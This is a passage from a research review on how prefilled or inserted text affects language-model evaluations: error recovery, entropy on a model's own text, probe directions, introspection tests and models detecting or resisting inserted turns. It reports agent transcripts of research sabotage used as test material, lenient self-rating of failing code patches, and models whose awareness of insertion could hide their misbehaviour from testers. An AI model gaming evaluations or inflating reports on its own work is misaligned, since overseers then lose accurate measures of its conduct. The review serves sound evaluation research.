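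Tsui also tested errors that models had made themselves. The formula doesn't work for these, because Tsui chose errors the models had left uncorrected, so their success rate in the first condition was zero by definition. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and may not have recognised the rest as errors. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that forced errors differ from natural ones. A researcher can insert a mistake that a model would easily recognise, but models mostly don't recognise the mistakes they make and leave in place, even when someone else appears to have made them. Tsui therefore treats the 64.5% as a property of the test design, not as an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in use.

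Moving the error to another turn changes its position as well as its apparent author. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) addressed this more directly in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They inserted a false claim into a model's reasoning and asked it to check its work. In some versions they also repeated the claim word for word as a user message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory. The most effective label raised the share of replies that explicitly rejected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points in ten of the 12 combinations of model and subject where the increase was statistically significant. Repetition alone doesn't explain the effect, because in a check on one model, repeating the claim within the model's own reasoning raised that share by only 7 points.

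Each combination had only 30 problems, and the team chose ones where the model had already failed to correct itself, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. The models' final answers also changed much less than their comments did. Often a model's response didn't mention the false claim but still reached the right answer. A tester who looks only for an explicit correction would wrongly conclude that the model had accepted the error.

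The user's turn is not a neutral baseline either, because models also defer to users. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) placed wrong answers either in the user's message, as a suggestion, or in the assistant's earlier replies. The performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. Repeating the mistake five times instead of once lowered performance by at least another 14%.

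Some of these wrong answers didn't reflect the model's own weaknesses, because if a model always solved a problem, the researchers used a random whole number between 0 and 100 as the mistake. They report that even errors a model wouldn't have made can lead it to fail. They then used reinforcement learning on conversations that contained mistakes. This improved performance after bad histories by 43% to 60% compared with the same training without the mistakes, much as practice at the edge of the track helps the racing program.

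### Recovering from inserted reasoning

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that reason at length, and often stop to question their own work, can recover from bad text in their reasoning. They used five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, an early open-weight reasoning model. They inserted four kinds of unhelpful text at the start of the reasoning: empty rambling, work on an unrelated question, work on a slightly altered question, and a wrong solution to the right question. They left the reasoning open so that the model could change course.

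The larger models recognised nearly all of the unrelated passages as unhelpful when the researchers asked about them directly. But when the researchers placed the passages at the start of the models' own reasoning, accuracy fell for every kind of passage, by as much as 92%. When they inserted only the first tenth of an unrelated passage, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest.

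Yang and colleagues read 30 of the largest model's failures on these short passages. In 28 of them, the model continued with the unrelated problem. It questioned itself in 29 of the 30, but only about details of the wrong problem. Adding a sentence that told the model to think again helped most when the inserted text was a wrong solution or complete work on an altered question. Even then, accuracy reached at most about half its level without any insertion.

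This seems to contradict the finding that thinking protects models from their past errors, but the errors were in different places. In the running-total task, they were in earlier answers, and the model began each turn with reasoning of its own. Yang and colleagues put the bad text inside the reasoning, so the model was already continuing from the error when it might have caught it.

The amount of bad text matters too. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a milder test, on questions that a model had already answered correctly with several steps of reasoning. The researchers altered one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The model carried the error through to a wrong answer in 27.8% of cases, openly corrected it in 26.9%, and reached the right answer without mentioning it in the other 45.3%. These rates depend on how the replies are classified, and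 a simpler set of rules put the share of wrong answers at 43.0%. Under both methods, most continuations recovered, perhaps because only one step was altered and the model could still use the question and the earlier reasoning.

### How a forced history can create a tendency

In all these experiments, the models used the history as evidence. Depending on the design, the history could indicate what kind of text they were continuing, which value to build on, which steps were finished or which question they were answering. Using the history this way is usually a strength, because a model that ignored its past work couldn't finish a long task. But it means a researcher who writes the history may supply the tendency the experiment was meant to measure.

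Suppose a tester inserts five earlier replies in which the assistant cheats on programming tasks, and the model then cheats on the sixth task 40% of the time. If it cheats 2% of the time after five honest replies of similar length, the inserted cheating has raised the rate by 38 percentage points. That matters in practice if one lapse tends to lead to others. But the test doesn't show how often the model would start cheating on its own. Likewise, inserting an agreeable opening to a reply to a harmful request, or reasoning about a moral choice, doesn't show how often the model would write such text itself.

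Varying the number of inserted lapses, as Sinha and colleagues did with errors, would show how quickly the rate climbs. A sharp rise after one lapse would be more worrying than a rise that appears only after five, because the model is far more likely to produce one lapse on its own than five. The best starting point is a lapse the model actually produced. A researcher who finds even a few of these among many ordinary runs can resample from just after each one and compare the results with those from the invented history. Tsui's check on natural errors suggests that the two could differ greatly.

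## How a model's internal states differ on its own text and on inserted text

A model processes inserted text the same way it processes its own, but training may make it sensitive to how closely the text matches what it would have written. Chat models learn partly from replies they generate themselves, and a model that detects that it is partway through its own reply can better predict the rest.

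### Lower entropy on a model's own replies

In 2026, researchers had five chat models answer the same 20 open-ended questions, such as how airplanes stay in the sky and what consciousness is. Each model then read its own answers and those of the others while the researchers recorded the entropy of its next-token predictions. All five had lower entropy on their own answers, by a factor of three to four across model families and sizes.

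Suppose a model's entropy averages 0.2 nats on its own text and 0.7 nats on someone else's (the figures are invented). An entropy of $H$ nats is equivalent to a choice between $e^H$ equally likely tokens, so the model would be choosing between about 1.2 tokens on its own text and 2.0 on the other text.

Models naturally assign higher probability to their own words than to words written by others. Lower entropy on their own text is a separate result, because a model's prediction of the next word could in principle be just as uncertain in another model's sentence as in its own.

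The gap grew with model size. Base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to hold a conversation, didn't show it. To find out when it appears, the researchers used OLMo-3, whose developers publish copies from each stage of training. The gap was already there after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example conversations by teacher forcing.

This fits poorly with the idea that models learn the difference by practising on their own replies, because supervised fine-tuning uses text from elsewhere. The researchers were surprised, and suggest that fine-tuning makes the model more confident about text in the assistant's turn, so its own replies contain more low-surprise tokens, which make its next predictions more confident still. They also found the effect was strongest when the model wrote as its default assistant character, and weaker when the system prompt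 gave it a different one.

### How surprise changes the next prediction

The chain reaction requires that an expected token lowers the entropy of the next prediction and an unexpected one raises it. To test this, the researchers took a fixed context in which the model's prediction had entropy $H$. They added one token with surprise $S$ and measured the new entropy, $H'$. They repeated this with 20 tokens from different parts of the distribution, from the most likely to fairly unlikely ones. The results fitted a straight line:

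$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx \alpha\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

The fraction on the right, the excess surprise, measures how much more surprising the token was than expected under the model's predictions. The slope $\alpha$ was about the same in all three settings tested: Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in chat format, the same model on web text without the chat format, and the base version on web text. The constant $\beta$ was close to zero on web text but strongly negative in chat format.

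Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1, $\beta$ is −0.2 in chat format, and the current entropy is 0.5 nats (these figures are also invented). A token with a surprise of 0.5 nats is exactly as surprising as expected, so the entropy falls by 20% to 0.4 nats. A token with a surprise of 2 nats has an excess of 3, so the entropy rises by 10% to 0.55 nats. On web text, where $\beta$ is zero, the first token would leave the entropy at 0.5 nats and the second would raise it to 0.65.

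When a model samples from its own predictions, the excess is zero on average, and in chat format the negative constant pulls entropy down. Text from another source usually contains more tokens to which the model gave low probability, and these push entropy back up. The base model's behaviour fits this account. When it sampled from its full distribution, its entropy stayed about flat throughout the passage, but when the researchers made it favour likely tokens, its entropy fell as those tokens accumulated.

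The researchers measured the constant for chat format at the end of the prompt, so the added token was always the first token of the reply. Several openings may be possible there, and the choice of one may settle much of what follows, so the drop could be smaller in the middle of a reply.

The researchers also found directions in the model's activations that track how surprising the latest token was. Pushing the activations towards high surprise raised the entropy of the model's prediction, and pushing them towards low surprise lowered it. So the model appears to use this representation in making its predictions.

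A model could show these differences without representing who wrote the text. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, describe similar patterns without appealing to self-recognition. They measured the effective number of next tokens as $e^H$, where $H$ is the average entropy over a reply. In Llama-3-70B, this number usually fell as the model wrote, in both the base and chat versions. Inserting unexpected text temporarily reversed the fall. Chat training reduced the number by a factor of two to five overall, and sometimes from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a reply.

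The entropy of Yang, Li and Holtzman's base model fell while the other base model's stayed flat, but the sampling methods may explain this difference. Yang, Li and Holtzman let the model choose only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability, which removes the most surprising tokens, much as favouring likely tokens does.

Giving base models a short opening in the style of a chat assistant also lowered the entropy of what followed. So forced text can reduce a model's uncertainty as well as increase it, if the text is of a familiar kind. It seems safest to read low entropy as a sign that the text so far has been predictable and looks like an assistant's reply. A model's own replies nearly always meet both conditions, but a well-chosen forced reply could too.

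### The same quantity in different directions

The activations may encode the same quantity differently on the two kinds of text, which is a more serious problem for anyone who builds probes. The cross-reading researchers looked at eight quantities, including the surprise of the latest token and the entropy of the next prediction. For each quantity, they sorted activations into groups by its value, from low to high, and averaged each group. These averages trace a curve through the space of activations.

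They then compared the curves from different settings using two measures. The cosine is 1 if two curves run in the same directions, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they partly oppose each other. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether two curves have the same shape, even if one is rotated relative to the other.

At layer 21 of 80, the chat and base versions of Llama-3.1-70B represented most of these quantities in similar directions when both processed the same web text, with cosines between 0.33 and 0.74 for seven of the eight. When the chat model processed its own replies, the cosines with the base model on web text were all negative, from −0.06 to −0.38. The CKA was still at least 0.79 for six of the eight quantities, so the curves mostly kept their shape but ran in different directions.

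That comparison changes the model, the format and the source of the text at once. The most important control keeps the model and the chat format fixed and swaps only the replies. The subspaces that represent entropy and surprise on the model's own text are still nearly orthogonal to those for swapped-in text, so the chat format alone can't explain the change.

For a linear probe, this matters a great deal. Suppose that surprise $s$ moves the activation along a direction $u$ on the model's own text and along $v$ on forced text, where both have length 1. A probe fitted on forced text might use $v$ as its weights. On the model's own text, its score is

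$$v \cdot (h_0 + s\,u) = v \cdot h_0 + s\,(v \cdot u)$$

where $h_0$ is the activation at zero surprise. If the cosine $v \cdot u$ is 0.05, the score changes only a twentieth as much as it should, and other variation in the activations may easily drown it out. If the cosine is negative, the score falls as surprise rises.

The direction for surprise on forced text is nearly orthogonal to the direction for surprise on the model's own text. This means only that finding one gives little help in finding the other, since two randomly chosen directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero 95% of the time. The result is still striking because both directions represent the same quantity in the same model.

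Most of these representations can be read out of the activations but don't seem to drive what the model does, with the exception of the direction for surprise. When the researchers pushed activations along the direction for output entropy, over a range that should have changed the entropy by 0.93 nats, the entropy changed by 0.04 nats in chat format and 0.06 on web text. A probe can thus measure a quantity accurately from a part of the activation that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. If such a direction rotates between the model's own text and inserted text, the model doesn't necessarily work differently on the two.

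In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) found related evidence using a very different measurement. They asked models to imagine the scenes described by picture captions. At each token of the reply, they measured how well the model's activations grouped captions whose pictures looked alike. On Qwen3-14B's own text, this measure changed in recognisable phases as the model went from a general preamble to repeating the prompt, recalling facts and describing the scene. When a model read text written by another model, the phases disappeared.

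This test used only two models, Qwen and OLMo3-7B-Think, and their text differed in quality as well as source. OLMo placed a Dublin power station in Canada, and such errors may be why its text eventually made Qwen's activations worse at grouping the captions. OLMo's activations, by contrast, grouped the captions better on Qwen's text than on OLMo's own.

### A topic chosen before the first word

The content of a chat model's reply also seems to be set before the reply begins. The cross-reading researchers wrote eight open prompts, such as a request to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and had the chat and base versions of Llama-3.1-70B each complete every prompt 50 times. For every prompt, the chat model's replies covered fewer topics than the base model's, and a larger share of them were about the most common topic.

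The researchers then tested what happens when a prefill departs from the expected topic. They paired each open prompt with a specific one. For example, they paired the open food prompt with a request to describe haggis. The prefill was the first few words of the model's own answer to the specific prompt, here "Haggis is". The researchers put it after the haggis prompt, where it was on-policy, and after the open food prompt, where it was usually off-policy, and measured entropy over roughly the next 300 tokens.

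The chat model's entropy was higher after the open prompt in all eight pairs. The model had written the prefilled words itself, and they were the same in both conditions, so an unfamiliar style can't have caused the difference.

Surprise can explain part of this, since "Haggis" is a much less likely first word when the user has asked for any food. The specific prompts also contain more information about the answer, which might have lowered the entropy by itself. But the base model had lower entropy after the open prompts, so extra information in the prompt doesn't lower entropy in every model. The researchers suggest that the prefill narrowed an otherwise open topic for the base model. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same prefill also fixed the topic after the specific prompt.

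In experiments with forced text, a few harmless words can put a model in a different internal state for hundreds of tokens. For example, prefilling a reply about one food when the model was about to discuss another changes the model's state as well as the topic.

### Checking a reply against an earlier state

If a chat model settles on a topic in advance, it could later compare its reply with that plan and notice a mismatch. The cross-reading researchers tested this by telling Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct there was a 50% chance they had written the start of its answer. The model answered the question, then labeled its answer "prefilled" or "not prefilled".

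After the model had answered, the researchers replaced part of its KV cache, changing only the entries for the user's message:

- To create a false verdict, they let the model choose its own food and answer freely. They then replaced the cache entries for the open prompt with those from the haggis prompt.
- To remove a correct verdict, they prefilled a reply about haggis after the open prompt. They then replaced the entries for the open prompt with those from the haggis prompt, which matched the prefilled text.

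The first change produced a false verdict of "prefilled" in all eight topics, but not at every point where the researchers tried it. They tested the second change on the five topics where short prefills reliably gave the model away. It lowered the probability of a "prefilled" verdict from between 0.56 and 0.99 to 0.16 for one topic and below 0.01 for the other four.

The change worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model began to analyse it. The answer's cache entries were untouched, so the model must have compared the answer with the user's message when it gave its verdict, and can't simply have relied on a judgment stored while reading the answer.

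This comparison also seems separate from the effect on entropy. The researchers split the influence of the replaced entries into a part within the directions that represent entropy and surprise and a part outside them. The part outside reproduced the whole effect on the verdict, and the part within didn't change it. A model can therefore have higher entropy after a prefill without reporting it, and its reports don't directly show how the prefill affected its predictions.

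The researchers interpret the verdict as a check against a stored intention, but a simpler explanation is possible. The entries for the user's message contain the question as well as any plan for answering it. After the first change, the model may in effect be processing a request for haggis followed by an answer about pizza. That mismatch could produce the verdict that something is wrong, without the model using any record of what it had planned to write.

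An experiment on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 comes closer to separating the two. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, showed the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. He then forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The model usually said it was an accident.

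Lindsey then added a vector for the concept of bread to the model's activations while it processed the original sentence, before the forced word. To find this vector, Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about bread and subtracted its average activations for other words. With the vector added, the model often accepted the forced word as intended and made up a reason for it.

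Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, planting the matching concept made the model call the word an accident less often. Planting a random other concept had a smaller effect, so the change can't come only from disturbing the activations. Lindsey found no similar reduction when he planted the matching concept after the forced word, during the follow-up question. If the reduction came from a general tendency to talk about bread, or to see bread as a sensible answer, the later planting should have produced it too.

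Lindsey kept the question and the sentence the same and measured whether the model could still copy the sentence correctly. In a related test with the same set-up, Opus 4.1 could do this while also naming the planted concept, when the concept was planted at moderate strength. So the model can take in the concept without losing the text it is reading, and a mismatch between question and answer is a less likely explanation here than in the cache experiment.

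It is still uncertain whether the model checks an intention in any rich sense. Planting the concept of bread in the sentence may simply make the word seem to fit the earlier context, and the model may be judging that fit rather than whether it had planned to say the word. Lindsey notes that the model could use anything from the raw text to a late-stage prediction of its own output, and suggests that a fairly simple circuit may compare the reply with earlier activations. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and weaker in other Claude models. In Opus 4.1, it peaked a little over halfway through the layers, while the model was best at reporting planted concepts about two thirds of the way through, so the two abilities may depend on different mechanisms.

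Other work on planted concepts makes that separation more plausible. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, asked two large open-weight models whether they detected an injected thought. The models could often report that something was there without identifying it, and "apple" made up 75% of Qwen3-235B's wrong guesses. In one version, the researchers forced the model's earlier reply to be a stray word such as "Bread." When nothing had been planted, this produced no false reports of an injected thought. In Lindsey's test of forced words, by contrast, the result depended on which concept was planted.

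The ability to report planted concepts also appears at a different point in training from the entropy gap. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports tests of a related model, OLMo-3.1-32B, after each stage of its training. After supervised fine-tuning, the model still claimed to detect planted concepts at least as often when there were none as when there were some. It first told the two cases apart after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two supplied replies. OLMo-3 already showed the entropy gap after supervised fine-tuning.

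A model may also deny that it intended forced text for reasons unrelated to any plan. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, put Lindsey's question to ten open-weight models after prefills that led them into harmful replies. They compared how often each model said it had intended its ordinary replies with how often it said so of its prefilled ones. In six models, they then removed a direction in the activations that is linked to refusing requests, and the gap between the two rates almost vanished. In Gemma-3-27B, the gap fell to 2.4 percentage points, while removing random directions left it at about 17.6.

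The Qwen models in this test showed almost no gap when the prefill was harmless but unrelated to the request. If they were checking the text against a planned topic, an unrelated prefill should have produced a gap, so they were probably reacting to the harmful content. The Gemma models did show a gap with harmless prefills, so harm can't be the only cue they use. Style is another possible cue. In their work on how often models notice inserted text, Wang and colleagues had text reworded in a model's own style while keeping its position and meaning the same.

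### What follows for directions fitted on forced text

If properties such as deception or harmful intent behave like entropy and surprise, a direction fitted on forced text may not match the direction for the same property on the model's own text. This is still an inference rather than a general result. The orthogonal subspaces concern entropy and surprise, which are closely tied to whether text is on-policy, and properties such as truthfulness may be more stable.

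Whether a probe fitted on forced replies also works on the model's own replies is better tested by fitting a second probe on the model's own replies, with the same model, prompts and format, and measuring both probes on both sets. If the forced-text probe does much worse than the second probe on the model's own replies, the property is still readable there but the forced-text probe has missed it. Comparing the two probes' directions wouldn't be enough, because a model can encode a property in several directions at once, and two probes with a cosine near zero may both work well on both kinds of text.

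Such a failure could mean that the probe learned how likely a reply is instead of whether it is true, or that the model represents truth along a different direction in its own text. The first explanation is plausible because many existing lie detectors partly track likelihood, as von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. Researchers can test it by matching the true and false replies on average surprise before fitting the probe. If the probe then works on the model's own text, likelihood was the problem. If it still fails but a probe fitted on the model's own replies succeeds, a change of direction is the more likely explanation.

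## How often models notice or resist inserted text

Inserted text can change a model's internal states without the model remarking on it or acting differently. Wang and colleagues used two behavioural measures of prefill awareness, a model's ability to tell inserted assistant text from its own. Detection is how often the model says, when asked, that some of its earlier text was inserted. Resistance is how often its final answer departs from the position in the inserted text, whether or not it mentions the insertion.

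### A test built on trivial preferences

If a model won't continue an inserted plan to seize power, it may have recognised the text as foreign, or it may object to the plan. Wang and colleagues therefore used choices that hardly matter, such as whether to grow tomatoes or herbs on a balcony. GPT-5 wrote 1,527 of these questions. For each model, they kept only the questions on which its preference was stable, which left between 346 and 673.

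In the main test, the researchers had the model under study write the inserted text itself, instructing it to argue for one of the two options. Opposite-direction text argued for the option the model normally rejects, and same-direction text argued for the one it normally picks. The researchers inserted the text into the model's reasoning, the start of its reply or an invented earlier turn. After the model replied, they asked it whether all its past text was genuine, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. They also asked this about unaltered replies, to count how often the model wrongly answered "not me".

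These are the results for Claude Opus 4.5 with opposite-direction text:

| Where the text went | Detected | Detected but followed | Resisted but not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the reply | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 never flagged its own untouched text, so a "not me" from it was good evidence of an insertion, but it caught only 35% of insertions. Wang and colleagues often report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on inserted and untouched text. Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy was 67.5%, compared with 50% for a model that always answers "me".

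Detection accuracy and resistance were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08 across all eight models, the three kinds of insertion and both directions. Opus 4.5, for example, followed most of the reply openings that it later disowned. After an invented earlier turn, it rarely noticed the insertion but often went back to its usual answer anyway.

Detection also varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 89% of the inserted reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 flagged almost none of it.

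### How the question changes the answer

When asked with the most effective wording, Opus 4.5 caught 95% of the inserted reasoning. For invented earlier turns, letting it reason first or describing the signs of an insertion raised its balanced accuracy from near 50% to about 70%. A plainer question, which asked only whether it had written every word, lowered detection in every condition. The cross-reading experiments described earlier, from *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), also gave the model a list of signs to look for, such as an abrupt change of style. Rates like these measure how well a model detects insertions with help, and it may detect far fewer when it isn't asked to look.

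A warning before the reply also raised Opus 4.5's resistance by 17 to 45 percentage points and its detection by 24 to 28. But the warning included an instruction not to be steered by text that wasn't the model's own, so some of the extra resistance may just be the model following that instruction. Even when the earlier turns had not been altered, the warning increased the share of final answers that departed from the model's own previous answer, from 1% to 12%.

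The figures for inserted reasoning need some caution. Closed models don't accept text in their hidden reasoning, so Wang and colleagues put it in the visible reply, after a tag that marks the start of thinking. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had flagged such a reply, it cited an odd structure 97% of the time, mostly meaning this tag. But the untouched reply they print for this condition also contains the tag. If that example is typical, the tag can't be what distinguished altered replies from untouched ones, and the model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

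### What drives detection and what drives resistance

To test the effect of style, Wang and colleagues had four other models rephrase the inserted text while keeping its argument and position. Rephrasing multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 to 22.7 in the three Claude models. (Multiplying the odds by 4.7 turns a rate of 20% into 54%.) Rephrasing had no clear effect on detection by Gemini 3 Flash, and on average it barely changed resistance.

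Some models missed even absurd style changes. When the researchers rewrote the text in pirate dialect, Opus 4.5 flagged 93% of it and DeepSeek V3 flagged none of it. A low detection rate therefore doesn't show that an insertion was a good imitation.

The direction of the argument affected resistance far more than detection. Arguing against the model's preference instead of for it multiplied the odds of resistance by 6.5 to 32.4 in the eight models. In the Claude models, it multiplied the odds of detection by less than 2.

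Direction alone doesn't show why models resist. A model that noticed the insertion and returned to its own view would produce the same pattern, because same-direction text already agrees with that view. Changes that affect only detection or only resistance are better evidence. Claude models noticed inserted text more when its style was more foreign, but they didn't resist it more. When the researchers added back questions on which Opus 4.5 had been less consistent, resistance rose steeply with the consistency of its preference, while detection stayed flat.

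A model can probably resist inserted text without recognizing that it was inserted. The user's question is still in the context after the insertion, and it still makes the usual answer likely. When the model commits to a choice, that tendency can outweigh a paragraph of argument for the other side, regardless of who wrote it. If so, resistance is a useful measure of how firmly a disposition holds against contrary text.

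Wang and colleagues assembled 331 higher-stakes questions about ethics and about statements an AI might endorse, such as wanting more power. On those Opus 4.5 answered consistently, its resistance to inserted reasoning was 87%, up from 49% on trivial questions, but its balanced detection accuracy fell from 67% to 53%. In 493 continuations where it resisted, it essentially never said the inserted text wasn't its own. Instead, it called the question loaded or treated the inserted answer as its own mistake, caused by overthinking.

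### Longer and more realistic transcripts

Safety testers usually insert something more serious than a harmless opinion. Wang and colleagues took 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent misbehaves, for example by sabotaging research, and had models continue them as if the earlier actions were their own. When asked afterwards who had taken those actions, Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts.

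This looks like much better detection than the 9% for invented turns about trivial choices. But the researchers had no transcripts of equally serious misconduct by Opus 4.5 itself, so they couldn't measure false alarms or distinguish detection from a tendency to disown anything shameful.

The same doubt applies to harmful replies that begin with a prefill. On average, the ten open-weight models that Nguyen and colleagues tested claimed 25% of these replies as intended and disowned the rest. Much of the disowning depended on the models' machinery for refusing requests, as the previous section explained, but the wording of the question also mattered. Qwen3-14B disowned 87% of its prefilled replies when asked whether it had meant them, but nearly always answered no when asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply.

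Researchers can count false alarms when the transcripts are harmless, because models can produce their own for comparison. Wang and colleagues collected coding tasks and ordinary chats from six models and asked each model which ones it had written. With the basic wording, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on the coding tasks and 52% on the chats, while GPT-5.2 had 41% and 74%. If either model could generally recognize its own writing, it should have done reasonably well on both.

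Some answers clearly depended on whether the coding work had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim successful work as their own. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote "I remember the whole thinking process" about a repair that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had made. Opus 4.6, by contrast, disowned most of its own successful work.

Another problem was that the testing software added a tag containing an identification code when it reloaded saved messages from GPT-5.2. The tag didn't appear in the software's transcript viewer, but it was in the text the models received, and Opus 4.5 sometimes gave it as the reason for its verdict. Removing the tags shifted Opus 4.5's answers on chats by 24 percentage points. Anyone who runs such a test should therefore check the exact text the model receives.

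To compare models on equal terms, the researchers took 198 existing conversations and replaced one assistant turn in each. They then asked 14 models how likely it was that the turn came from a different source. The tested models hadn't written the original turns either, so this measures whether a model notices a turn that doesn't fit the rest of the conversation, not whether it recognizes its own writing. Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.34, which means it usually rated the original turns as more suspicious than the replacements.

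Newer Claude models tended to score higher, from 0.52 for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 0.71 for Sonnet 4 and 0.80 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released much stronger models than any in this comparison, so current models may score higher.

When the researchers only asked the models to continue, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies. In one conversation about Holocaust denial, the researchers replaced a turn with a stray passage about a software tool. Claude Sonnet 4 put the chance of insertion at 100% when asked, but when told to continue, it ignored the passage and responded to the rest of the conversation. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier post by some of the same researchers (Africa, Souly and colleagues), also described models' ability to notice inserted text as shallow, inconsistent and rarely spontaneous.

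A model may notice inserted text and have no reason to mention it, so reading its replies for complaints is a poor way to check whether it noticed.

### Changes to a model's reasoning

The evidence so far suggests that reasoning models seldom notice when somebody else has changed their reasoning, even though they often recheck their own steps. In 2025, Cywiński and colleagues edited the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on mathematics problems. The models rarely flagged the edits, although they were more likely to notice ones that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision.

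Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested this more systematically on four open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. They altered the reasoning in half the cases, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models did no better than guessing without a warning that someone might have edited their reasoning, and usually only slightly better with one. Even when the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning, most results on two of the three question sets were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

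The models were about as good at spotting changes to another model's reasoning as to their own. This suggests that they notice reasoning that looks odd rather than reasoning that differs from their own. In a further test that supports this, Napa and colleagues told the models that one step had changed and asked which one. On one set of questions, the models found an irrelevant added step 42.5% to 89.5% of the time, but a deleted or reworded step only a few percent of the time.

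Models may recognize their own final replies better than their own reasoning. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) cites earlier findings that some chat models, unlike base models, can recognize their own writing even outside the original conversation. Napa and colleagues suggest that this skill may not extend to reasoning.

A model can also recover from altered reasoning without attributing it to anyone. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) disrupted models' reasoning at fixed points on mathematics, science and logic tasks. The models mostly recovered, and expressing doubt seemed central to their recovery. But *Process or Result?* (2025) found that small changes at the end of the supplied reasoning could lead models to ignore the correct steps that came earlier. Recovery depends on the content and position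 of the altered text, as it did with the unhelpful thoughts that Yang and colleagues inserted.

### When the label decides who wrote it

A model may also judge who wrote a text by the text's role in the conversation. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 25 open-weight models the same text labelled as an assistant, user or system message, then asked who had written it. Seven models attributed the assistant version to themselves, though they had not necessarily written it. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, gave the answer "you" a probability of 0.77 for the assistant version and at most 0.07 for the others.

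The label left a trace in these models' activations. When Li and colleagues removed a few of the directions that carried this trace, the models they tested stopped saying the text was their own. The other 18 models didn't reliably recognise assistant messages as their own in this test, though six of them had the same kind of trace.

When a model is asked who wrote an inserted turn and answers "me", it may have judged only by whose turn the text is in, rather than examining the style and missing the difference. This is sensible in ordinary use, because the assistant's side of the conversation is the model's only record of what it wrote.

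### Whether forced text flatters a model

Prefill awareness could make a model look better behaved than it is. Suppose a model would continue its own misconduct 60% of the time, but always stops when it recognises that the misconduct was inserted. If it recognises 90% of insertions, a tester will see it continue only 6% of the time.

The link between noticing and stopping seems weaker in the results on trivial preferences, where Opus 4.5 followed most of the reply openings it later disowned. Wang and colleagues asked about authorship only after the reply, so the question itself may have prompted the suspicion. But the effect of warnings suggests that a model may act on the possibility of inserted text if it is already aware of it, and a model with something to hide would have more reason to do so than one with a mere preference about games.

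Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models tended to rate the same code patch or risky action more favorably when it was placed in their own turn than when it was shown in a user's message.

GPT-5's ratings of its own patches separated those that passed the tests from those that failed with an AUROC of 0.99 when the patches appeared in a user's message. The AUROC fell to 0.89 when GPT-5 rated the patches in the same reply where it wrote them, mainly because it rated failing patches too highly. Claude Sonnet 4 still had an AUROC of 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's patches as if it had written them itself.

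Across pairs of models, the bias toward lenient ratings was strongest when a model rated what it had really written, and it was often weak or absent for other models' work. It also appeared with forced text in some settings, such as a set of invented computer-use scenarios. Simply telling a model that it had written a patch hardly changed its rating. A developer who tests a self-reviewing model on forced examples may therefore overestimate how well it will catch failures in its own work.

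Khullar and colleagues conclude that models recognise their own output in some way. Familiar wording alone can't explain the bias, because the same patch got a harsher rating when it appeared in the user's message. The bias seems to require both familiar text and its placement in the assistant's turn, and it can affect a rating even when nobody asks the model who wrote the text.

However, the cues that reveal inserted text may be easy to remove. In the main experiment by Wang and colleagues, the tested model wrote the inserted text itself on request, and the result didn't read quite like its normal replies. When the researchers first showed the model five of its own unaltered replies to imitate, Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning, from 35% to 0% for reply openings, and from 9% to 0% for earlier turns. Sonnet 4.5's rate for inserted reasoning fell from 89% to 4%.

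Resistance also fell, though by less. Either some of it had depended on noticing the style, or text in the model's own voice was more persuasive. The passages were short and concerned trivial choices. A long agent history has many more places where a cue could appear, including the format of its tool calls and the quality of the work.

A tester can learn more by varying the inserted text than by asking the model about it. If the rate of misconduct stays low as the inserted text gets closer to the model's own style, stylistic cues are unlikely to explain the low rate. If the rate rises, tests with cruder insertions probably underestimated how often the model misbehaves.

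## How far into a response safety tuning reaches

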